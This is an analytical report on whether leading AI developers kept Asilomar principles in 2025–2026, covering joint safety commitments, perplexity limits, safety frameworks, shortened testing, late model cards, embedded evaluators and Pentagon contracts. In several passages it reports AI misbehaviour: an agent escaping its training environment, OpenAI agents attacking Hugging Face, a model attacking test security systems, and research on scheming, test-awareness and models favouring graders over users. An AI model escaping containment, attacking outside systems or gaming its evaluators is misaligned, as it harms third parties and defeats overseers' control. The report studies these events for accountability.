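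The employees promised nothing on behalf of their companies and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option to do so. Some of them were senior, though, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and Anca Dragan, the Asilomar signatory in charge of AI safety at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved, which would have been cooperation in the sense of principle 5.

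Amodei went further on the weekend of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. Progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, among them the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He then proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments and report incidents.
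2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei added that pacing meant companies taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were. It did not mean halting training.

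*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman and Musk were among those calling for a slowdown. Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share sale. That delay could ease investor pressure to move quickly, but it isn't a safety measure and no rival took part in it.

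The three developers that quickly endorsed the essay were still only calling for the industry to slow down. It is easy to agree with that when no company has to go first, and praising the essay did not commit any of them to Anthropic's first step.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

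The promise to meet is the most direct commitment to principle 5 that xAI and OpenAI have made together. Musk signed for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft, whose AI division Mustafa Suleyman runs, was not among the six signatories. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Regular meetings could produce common standards, but two months later the companies had not published any.

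### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to make a shared limit measurable. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. If those probabilities are q₁, q₂, ..., q_N, then

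log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ... + ln q_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI published prediction-error scores for its own models for the first time. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Over this seemingly small gain, the models progressed from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics.

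Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposed that they promise not to cross certain limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

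Comparing companies is difficult because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms for the whole passage total 1,040 for each. One developer's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the passage | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Number of tokens | 1,300 | 1,600 |
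| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total divided by number of words | 1.04 | 1.04 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, Developer B would have to stop and Developer A could continue, although their models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that this problem also arises in practice. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens does fix this distortion. But Davidmanheim's complaint was partly that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

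Even after that correction, the companies would have to score their models on the same text, and a model that had seen the text in training would do misleadingly well. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favor the more accurate of two models, because it also rewards or punishes confidence.

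Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought a developer could easily worsen its model's perplexity on purpose while barely weakening the abilities it cared about. He also objected that the limit would cover only pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leave later training unrestricted. He added that researchers would keep discovering better methods during any pause, so progress might jump when it ended. He preferred limits on computing power or compulsory delays before companies deploy new models. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most measures but agreed that limiting pretraining alone would not be enough.

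These objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki did propose using it with "other measurements". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a METR employee who made a useful point in favor of perplexity. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually loosen, while a limit based on measuring the resulting model would not.

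OpenAI's publication of its scores was more impressive than its proposal for a shared limit. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so the company gave up something of commercial value to make a shared limit possible. Publication would have become a joint act if rivals had published comparable scores. The proposal does not set a first limit, and no other company had adopted it by early December.

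### Two essays on one day

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman each published an essay about the pace of AI, within hours of each other. Altman wrote his, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with Brockman. It gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles in the essay. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

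The two men wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That reading is too dismissive of the proposal's demand for proof of safeguards, which would be a real restriction once somebody set a threshold. Until then, OpenAI can't break the commitment, so the proposal is only a call for limits.

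*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which carries out the first of September's three steps. It also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and a controlled pace. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones.

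### Did anyone slow down?

Two developers say they accepted a delay. Anthropic's was the more deliberate, since Amodei said no incident had caused it. He also said that American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead in a six-week delay.

In September an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and the company suspended work on its strongest models, Constantin reported. Altman and Brockman wrote that the suspension came "at a real competitive cost". It is weaker evidence of restraint than a voluntary delay, because OpenAI was fixing a fault that had already let an agent escape. It is still some evidence, because a company determined to win whatever the consequences would have kept training.

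Outsiders can't easily check either claim. In the replies to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, answered that an employee would probably expose such a public statement if it were false. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but embedded evaluators with permission to report what they see would be better.

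OpenAI's release dates give no sign of a slower pace. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared at the beginning of September, the day after OpenAI announced Astra, then its newest model. The company released GPT-6.2 Sol Pro on 17 November, about 11 weeks after the Astra announcement, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). Altman's call for a slowdown and OpenAI's own pause both fell between those two dates. A year earlier, OpenAI took 14 weeks to go from GPT-5, in August 2025, to GPT-5.1 in November, and another four to reach GPT-5.2.

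| OpenAI releases | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 (August to November 2025) | 14 weeks |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (November to December 2025) | 4 weeks |
| Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol Pro (September to November 2026) | About 11 weeks |

This comparison can't prove that the pause had no effect. A company trains a model months before releasing it, so a delay in September might affect only the releases of 2027. Anthropic's delay might also affect only later releases, because it applies to a model the company had not yet begun to pretrain. Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. The dates do show that Altman's endorsement in September didn't lead OpenAI to stop releasing models while the industry worked out common rules. Google and xAI, whose leaders endorsed the same essay, don't appear to have announced any delay.

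Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His position is consistent if a careful leader raises everyone's standards more than it speeds everyone up, but nobody has measured either effect.

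### The joint cryptography statement

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI finally published something together. They announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. Both were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and both brought forward their own systems' move to safer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

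This is the best evidence of cooperation in 2026. Each company gave up the credit for publishing a major mathematical result and accepted an expensive change to its systems on a shared timetable. The statement also protects people from a race to publish first. If either company had released its method to embarrass the other, attackers could have used it before banks and governments were ready.

This cooperation has limits as evidence about principle 5. The companies made the discoveries separately, and the government had a strong interest in secrecy, so the companies may have had little choice about withholding the methods. They also did not agree to slow anything, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies cooperated on handling a danger their models had revealed, but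 kept competing to build the next model.

### Antitrust law and distrust

Developers accused of doing too little can reasonably point to US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among the leading AI companies to hold back better models could look like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against an agreement that its chief executive had called for.

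This reply is a good defense on limits to pace but a much weaker one under principle 5, which concerns cooperation on safety standards and does not mention pace. The companies exchanged safety tests in 2025 and coordinated their response to the cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, so the law evidently permits a good deal of cooperation. Rivals could test each other's models before release, or agree on what counts as a reportable incident, without deciding how many models anyone may sell. A developer can also delay its own model without asking a competitor, as Anthropic did.

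Distrust is the other obstacle. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Personal relations make this worse. SiliconANGLE reported that Altman had criticized people so afraid of AI that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety, and took this as a veiled reference to Amodei. Investors also reward speed. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and Anthropic went public two months later.

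Altman himself rejected part of this excuse when he told an audience at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Yet OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. The two positions are compatible only if a company meets a minimum standard whatever its rivals do and seeks agreement for anything more demanding. Distrust may explain why no common limit exists, but it can't fully excuse the absence of cooperation, because principle 5 would hardly be necessary among developers who trusted one another.

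### Verdict on the duty to cooperate

OpenAI under Altman has partly kept principle 5. The exchange of tests in 2025 and the cryptography statement in 2026 were joint acts with real downsides, which is more than the lenient reading requires. But they were isolated, and OpenAI first proposed common limits on its own models more than eight years after the Charter. Even if OpenAI cut corners elsewhere, this record is enough to rule out a finding that it broke the principle as a whole, unless it abandoned a safety measure it had agreed with rivals.

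Google DeepMind under Hassabis has also partly kept the duty to cooperate, though the evidence is weaker. It published safety research with OpenAI in 2017, and Google helped found the Frontier Model Forum, but Google is not known to have done anything like the 2025 exchange.

xAI under Musk meets only the most lenient reading. Musk signed the pause letter, endorsed Amodei's essay and put his name to the White House accord, and of these only the accord was an agreement between rivals. Nothing on the public record shows xAI bearing a cost for safety together with a competitor. The finding is partly kept, by the narrowest margin, and it depends on treating a promise to meet as cooperation. If the meetings never produce a standard, that will be hard to defend.

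## Safety research, testing and disclosure under competition

A developer that skips its own tests to release a model sooner can fall short of principle 5, even if it attends every joint meeting on safety. How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI test and document their models also bears on principles 2 (funding research into beneficial use), 4 (trust and transparency) and 21 (planning for catastrophic risks).

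### Safety teams and published research

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both paid for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of the results reflect badly on their own products. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint projects between OpenAI and Apollo, an organization that tests models for deception. One stress-tested training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Another showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. A third, which OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish, found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favor the preferences of whoever grades them over users' instructions.

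In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety whose authors include Shane Legg, a signatory of the Principles. xAI has published hardly any comparable research.

### How a safety framework works

All three developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI first issued its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and the 2025 version works in three steps.

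1. **Threshold.** OpenAI identifies a way in which a model could help cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then describes the ability a model would need. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
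2. **Test.** Automated tests estimate how close a model is to each threshold. Testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, because a criminal might find a way around the refusals. They treat the score as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.
3. **Safeguard.** A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and security against theft. A Critical model needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

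A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar sequence. It adds "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. But it requires measures against misuse, such as refusal training and monitoring, only when the company releases a model to outsiders, not when it uses the model internally or develops it further.

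xAI's policy has become harder to check. The February 2025 draft by xAI (2025) left the thresholds for malicious use to "a future version". The version that xAI (2025) issued that August outlined "quantitative thresholds", among them that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. The replacement that xAI (2026) adopted in June has no such figures in its sections on assessing and accepting risk. It requires instead that risks be "acceptable" before xAI develops or releases a model. The new rule covers development, which is an improvement, because xAI was not among the eight companies with conditions for halting development in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 frameworks. Yet an outsider could have tested whether Grok answered one restricted request in 20, and nobody outside xAI can test what it finds acceptable.

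OpenAI's and Google's frameworks also depend heavily on the companies' own judgment. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment", and the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found limited external accountability. These criticisms are fair, but a framework can still change what a company does even if the company makes the final decision.

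### OpenAI's framework in use

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing its own model over such concerns.

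OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

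The company's evidence for that judgment included a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack those systems in 56% of cases when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but given Apollo's finding about models that know they are being tested, a score of zero doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

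OpenAI did not follow its framework in the strictest sense. The safest reading of the rule on Critical models would have required a complete halt, but OpenAI continued some work on Astra that met the new security requirements. In 2025 the company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so by 18 August 2026. The framework did lead OpenAI to accept a real delay, but an embarrassing failure of its research precautions also contributed to the pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools.

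### The pledge of 20% of computing power

OpenAI has a much worse record on its most specific promise of research funding. In July 2023 it announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the principles, and Jan Leike. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The words "to date" fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge and 1,000 later, the pledged 20 units would be 2% of the new total. The pledge could therefore meet the lenient reading of principle 2 but fail the strict one, which requires funding to grow with investment.

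The team apparently never received even the fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had received far less than 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike both left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

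In OpenAI's defense, the four years do not end until July 2027, and other teams continued to work on alignment. But OpenAI has not published how much computing power it has spent on the promised work, though it controls the figures that could refute the reports. Altman, who ran the company, is mainly responsible. Sutskever co-led the team that was short of resources, and nobody has suggested that he withheld them.

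OpenAI's August 2026 statement includes a similar figure that could easily mislead readers. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That is a substantial amount, but it is used to watch models at work, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on how to align future models. The 20% is also relative only to the activity that OpenAI monitors, not to all of the company's computing power.

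### Shorter testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of its successor, GPT-4o, into about a week that May, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

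In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers' time had been cut from months to days, and that the people it interviewed blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI's revised framework came out shortly after these reports.

OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for part of the change. Its framework calls for automated tests because the company releases models more often, and many releases are updates to systems it has already studied. A shorter testing period need not mean less testing, because a computer can repeat overnight thousands of known tests that would once have taken people weeks.

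Automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A one-week test would have missed them unless somebody already knew what to look for.

The GPT-4o reports are stronger evidence of corner-cutting than the 2025 reports because they describe a particular model whose tests were compressed to meet a launch date. The 2025 reports describe a general practice that better tools may partly justify. The GPT-4o evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees, and OpenAI did complete the tests. But the definition of corner-cutting includes weakening a safety measure as well as skipping one, and fitting tests around a fixed launch date leaves little room to act on a bad result.

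### Models released before their safety documents

A model card or system card is a developer's description of a model, its known weaknesses and its safety test results. By 2025 the leading developers usually published one at launch, so this practice is a fair baseline. All three signatory-led developers released at least one model that year without publishing a card at launch.

| Model | Public release | Model or system card | Delay |
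|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None at launch | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and said it had tested the model. Its current framework allows it to skip a full assessment for low-risk releases, such as releases to a small number of trusted testers. But Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, so calling it experimental did not reduce the number of people who could misuse it. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need its own card. This argument is more plausible because OpenAI already had stronger models, but it lets the company decide which models need documentation.

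xAI has the weakest excuse, because Grok 4 was its most capable model and the company advertised it as the best in the world. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. For six weeks nobody outside could see the results, and the company's safety framework was still the draft without thresholds. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the launch, and although they worked for competitors, the dates bear them out.

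The evidence supports a finding that Google and xAI cut corners on disclosure, but missing documents don't establish that either company skipped the tests themselves. Without those documents, users and outside researchers had to rely on the companies' word during the weeks when a new model attracts the most attention.

### Clauses about careless competitors

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI also wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for persuasion. OpenAI considered persuasion outside its definition of severe harm and moved it to other policies. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers.

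The full clause is narrower than the quoted words. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that a rival has released or developed such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only if it announces the change, the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous alternative exists. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a weapon, and each has a 20% chance of getting it from the rival's model and a 1% chance from OpenAI's. If they all go straight to the rival, about 20 get help, and OpenAI could let the chance for its own model rise to 10% without adding to that total.

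Determined people would try both models, however. If success with one is independent of success with the other, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8%

and if OpenAI's figure rises to 10%, it becomes

1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

About seven more people would succeed, even though OpenAI's model would still be twice as safe as its rival's. The clause, applied honestly, would forbid the change in this second case because the overall risk goes up. But OpenAI would have to decide which case it faced while losing customers to a competitor.

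Google DeepMind's framework contains a similar allowance. When the company decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk of its own release "likely low". The passage includes none of OpenAI's three conditions, so Google would not have to announce that it was relying on a rival's weak safeguards, or stay safer than the rival.

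Neither clause breaks principle 5 by itself, because each only permits a company to weaken a safeguard, and neither company is known to have used its clause. But both are hard to reconcile with the principle's purpose. Under principle 5, a developer that sees a rival cutting corners should work with others to stop it, whereas the clauses set out when the developer may reduce its own protections.

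### Anthropic's pause commitment and the case against pausing alone

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped its unilateral promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In a passage quoted by Axios, the company reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

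The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It remains unclear whether anyone who runs Anthropic signed the principles, so its decision cannot count against the signatories. The decision is still a useful comparison because signatory-led developers face the same incentives and could give the same reason.

The argument against pausing alone is serious. If the most careful developer stops for two years and the others do not, the others will build the most capable systems, attract the customers and advise governments. The pause would then shift influence to the people least worried about the danger.

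The argument has two weaknesses. First, its strength depends on the length of the pause. A company that stops for two years may never catch up, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and released Astra soon afterwards. Anthropic delayed its next round of pretraining that autumn without waiting for its rivals. The argument is therefore a much better reason to refuse an open-ended pause than to refuse a short one to fix a known fault. Second, any developer can use it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each regard themselves as the most careful, each has a reason to continue, and none of them stops even if all three would prefer to.

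Principle 5 does not require anyone to pause. It shares the argument's premise that one developer's caution may not be enough, but it calls for developers to cooperate. A developer that refuses to stop alone has all the more reason to seek a joint rule. Anthropic sought one later in 2026, calling for a global pause in June and common limits in September.

The argument does not justify cutting corners. A company that drops a test because its rivals dropped theirs is doing what the principle was written to prevent. Whether Anthropic's decision cut a corner depends on whether its old promise was a useful safety measure. If pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, the company replaced a bad rule. But if a short pause would often give it time to make a model safe, it weakened its published commitment in order to keep up with rivals, and a developer led by a signatory would have cut a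 corner by doing the same.

### Openness with outsiders and staff

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest comparison of what AI companies disclose. Its third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data, labor and computing power behind a company's main model, the model's abilities and risks, and its use after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it discloses enough information to meet.

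The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Part of the fall reflects the addition of several secretive companies and some new indicators, but OpenAI's own score also fell, from 49 the year before. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models on society.

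These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with poor practices can still score well. Suppose one developer publishes that it tested a model for two days, and another tests for six months but publishes nothing. The first gets credit for disclosure, although the second was more careful. The index is therefore good evidence on principle 4 but weak evidence on principle 5.

Disclosure has also become less voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. OpenAI (2026) said its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, showed how its practices matched the California law and the European Union's code of practice. Signatories deserve less credit under principle 4 for releasing information that the law now requires them to release.

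Outside inspection is a better check than a company's own reports, and OpenAI has begun to allow it on narrower terms than Altman promised. In September 2026 he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards and whether OpenAI could detect such behavior. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

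The restrictions matter most when assessors want to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to speak to employees at all. An ordinary employee would have both kinds of access. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

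In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the program did not fulfill Altman's promise. The terms he quoted give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The arrangement goes well beyond a company's usual self-assessment but clearly falls short of employee-like access.

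OpenAI's treatment of its own safety staff counts more heavily against it. Until May 2024, its exit agreements included terms under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman apologized and OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox revealed them. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety.

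According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the people OpenAI dismissed had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. That makes the timing troubling, but it does not prove retaliation, because a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who works on a sensitive inquiry. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the internal evidence. The dismissals may have the same effect on other staff whoever is right. The researchers said that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If the researchers are right, OpenAI will hear about fewer faults in time to correct them.

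### Verdicts

| Principle | OpenAI under Altman | Google DeepMind under Hassabis | xAI under Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Research Funding | Partly kept | Partly kept | Cannot be judged |
| 4 Research Culture | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| 5 Race Avoidance | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| 21 Risks | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept |

On principle 2, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly fund safety research, but neither publishes figures showing whether the funding has kept pace with investment. The reports about the 20% pledge make it unlikely that OpenAI meets the strict reading. xAI's compliance cannot be judged because the company discloses neither its spending on safety research nor enough research for an outsider to estimate it. Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute does not count because he made it two years before he signed.

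On principle 4, OpenAI's exit agreements were incompatible with a culture of trust while they lasted, but its joint research and the access it now gives outsiders are too substantial to conclude that it broke the principle. Google DeepMind's research and framework count in its favor, but its late model card counts against it. xAI barely passes, mainly because it has released the full weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some older Grok models, so anyone can study them.

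The findings on principle 5 combine this evidence with each developer's record of cooperation. OpenAI cut a corner on GPT-4o, and Google cut a smaller corner by delaying the document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both have also cooperated with rivals on safety. xAI released Grok 4 without documentation and had no agreement with any rival on safety, so its finding would be "broken" if based on 2025 alone. Its overall finding is "partly kept" only because it promised at the White House in September 2026 to meet the other developers.

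A published plan is the least that principle 21 can require. OpenAI has had one since December 2023 and Google DeepMind since May 2024, and OpenAI has shown that it will delay a model because of its plan. Nobody can tell whether either plan is commensurate with the danger, but OpenAI's safeguards were too weak to stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face. xAI released its first models more than a year before it published a draft plan, and its current plan has too few measurable limits to deserve more than the lenient finding.

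## The arms race in lethal autonomous weapons

All three signatory-led developers now supply the US military. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Supplying the military doesn't by itself break principle 18, which covers only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. It is harder to say whether any signatory's company has helped to build such weapons or made the race more likely.

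### What feeds the race

A company might contribute to the arms race by building the weapons, supplying AI models for them, dropping a ban on weapons work, or bidding for a military contract.

Knowingly building lethal autonomous weapons or supplying AI for them breaks principle 18. Dropping a company ban on this work doesn't supply anyone with a weapon, so it can't break the principle by itself. But on the strict reading, signatories must also help prevent the arms race, and a company that drops its ban makes this harder by showing governments and rivals that one more supplier may be available. Bidding for a contract shows that a company is willing to do the work, but a company that loses or withdraws its bid has supplied nothing.

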